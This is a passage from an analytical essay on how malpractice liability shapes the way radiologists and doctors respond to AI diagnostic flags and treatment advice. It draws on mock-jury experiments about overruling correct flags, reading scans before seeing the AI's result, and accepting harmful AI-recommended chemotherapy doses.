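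Some of the extra blame for overruling the AI is reasonable, because a flag gives the radiologist information, and dismissing it can be a worse mistake than overlooking the same finding without help. But jurors in a malpractice case see a flag that turned out to be right and none of the false alarms the radiologist correctly dismissed. At the lower cut-off at Johns Hopkins, about 98% of flagged examinations were false alarms. A juror who didn't know this could easily think ignoring a flag was reckless.

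This could change which patients radiologists test. Suppose a radiologist considers a miss 20 times as bad as a false alarm, so she orders tests when the chance of disease is above about 5%. If an AI flag raises her chance of losing a lawsuit over a miss from 56% to 75%, and legal risk is all she cares about, a miss becomes about a third worse for her. Her threshold for flagged patients would fall to about 3.6%. She would order more tests for these patients, including many the AI had flagged wrongly.

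The experiment suggests no similar pressure when the AI marks nothing. Jurors were slightly less likely to blame a radiologist who missed the bleeding along with the AI than one who missed it alone, though the difference may be due to chance. Yet the absence of marks led the Nottingham readers to miss more cancers. Fear of a lawsuit would give them a reason to take the AI's marks seriously but little extra reason to search unmarked areas.

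### Reading once or twice

The same team then tested whether radiologists would be blamed less if they read the scan before seeing the AI's result. In *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*, 282 participants read about a 50-year-old whose brain scan the AI had correctly flagged. The radiologist saw no bleeding, and the patient received a clot-dissolving drug and then suffered irreversible brain damage.

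When the radiologist had read the scan once, with the AI's result available, 106 of 142 participants (75%) sided with the patient. When she had read it first without AI and then again with it, 74 of 140 (53%) did. The difference is 22 percentage points, with a plausible range of roughly 11 to 33. The 53% is close to the 56% who sided with the patient in the earlier experiment when the radiologist had no AI. Penn State's *How AI integrated clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* reports that both experiments used the same case. Reading the scan first without AI may therefore remove most of the added liability risk of disagreeing with the AI.

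AuntMinnie's *Can AI reduce malpractice risk for radiologists?* suggests that jurors may see a single reading as passive deference to the AI. This explanation is odd because the radiologist in this case had rejected the AI's finding. Jurors may just have thought that a radiologist who looked twice had taken more care. The experiment can't separate the effect of looking twice from the effect of looking before seeing the AI's result. A third group, in which the radiologist looked twice with the AI's result on the screen both times, would help separate the two.

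It is also unknown whether two readings reduce blame when the AI misses the finding (AJMC, 2026). Brian Sheppard, a law professor on the team, told Radiology Business that such results could help hospitals decide which AI products to buy, which workflow to require and whether to settle a case. A hospital might then adopt double reading mainly for legal protection. That wouldn't guarantee better diagnoses, since the veterinary radiologists who read first hardly ever changed their answers, even though the AI was often right.

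### Accepting advice that causes harm

Legal scholars had worried that doctors would avoid useful AI because following unusual advice could expose them to lawsuits. *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer, 2021) tested this in an experiment with 2,000 US adults. *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* (Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiment in the United States and extended it to Germany, where court-appointed experts have much more influence over malpractice cases.

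Participants read about a woman with ovarian cancer whose doctor consulted the hospital's AI system about her chemotherapy dose. The AI recommended either the standard dose or an unusual one, and the doctor accepted or rejected the advice. The treatment harmed the patient in every version. Participants rated from 1 to 7 whether other reasonably careful doctors could have made the same decision.

| AI's advice and doctor's response | Dose given | US public | German physicians | German public |
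|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard dose, accepted | Standard | 5.45 | 6.03 | 5.24 |
| Standard dose, rejected | Unusual | 4.74 | 5.31 | 4.73 |
| Unusual dose, accepted | Unusual | 5.16 | 6.07 | 4.80 |
| Unusual dose, rejected | Standard | 5.03 | 5.79 | 4.94 |

(The paper prints the 6.07 as 60.07, which is impossible on this scale.)

A doctor who rejected the standard dose had both overruled the AI and departed from normal care, so either could have lowered the ratings in the second row. Comparing doctors who gave the same dose isolates the effect of agreeing with the AI. Among the US public, agreeing with the AI raised the rating by 0.42 points whichever dose the patient received, while giving the standard dose raised it by 0.29. The corresponding averages were 0.50 and 0.22 for German physicians, and about 0.19 and 0.33 for the German public, who therefore gave more weight to standard care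 than to agreement with the AI.

The differences are modest, and even the lowest average is above the middle of the scale. The study also included only 248 German physicians. But the results suggest that medical experts, like lay jurors, may favour agreement with AI. A doctor who gives an unusual dose that harms the patient looks more reasonable if the AI recommended it, which gives doctors a legal incentive to follow advice that may be wrong.

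### How liability encourages agreement

A radiologist who follows a false alarm may send a healthy woman for a biopsy but is unlikely to face the kind of lawsuit that follows a missed cancer. If she overrules a correct flag, the record contains strong evidence against her. The legally safer habit is to act on flags even when she disagrees with them. Clinician-side zero weight would be risky for her, and so would the frequent dismissals that a sensitive screening tool requires.

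Hospitals could reduce this pressure by recording how often the software's flags are wrong on their own patients, so that a jury could consider that record when judging an override. The mock trials are only a rough guide to whether this would work, because participants read short descriptions and, unlike real jurors, heard no competing experts and did not have to reach a verdict together.

None of these experiments involved drug alerts, but an overridden alert could look just as bad in court, because the software's log would show that the doctor closed the warning. Software companies that fear lawsuits are also likely to keep too many alerts, which adds to alert fatigue. If a company removes a warning and a patient is later harmed, lawyers can point to the missing warning, but they would find it much harder to blame an injury on 50 irrelevant warnings.
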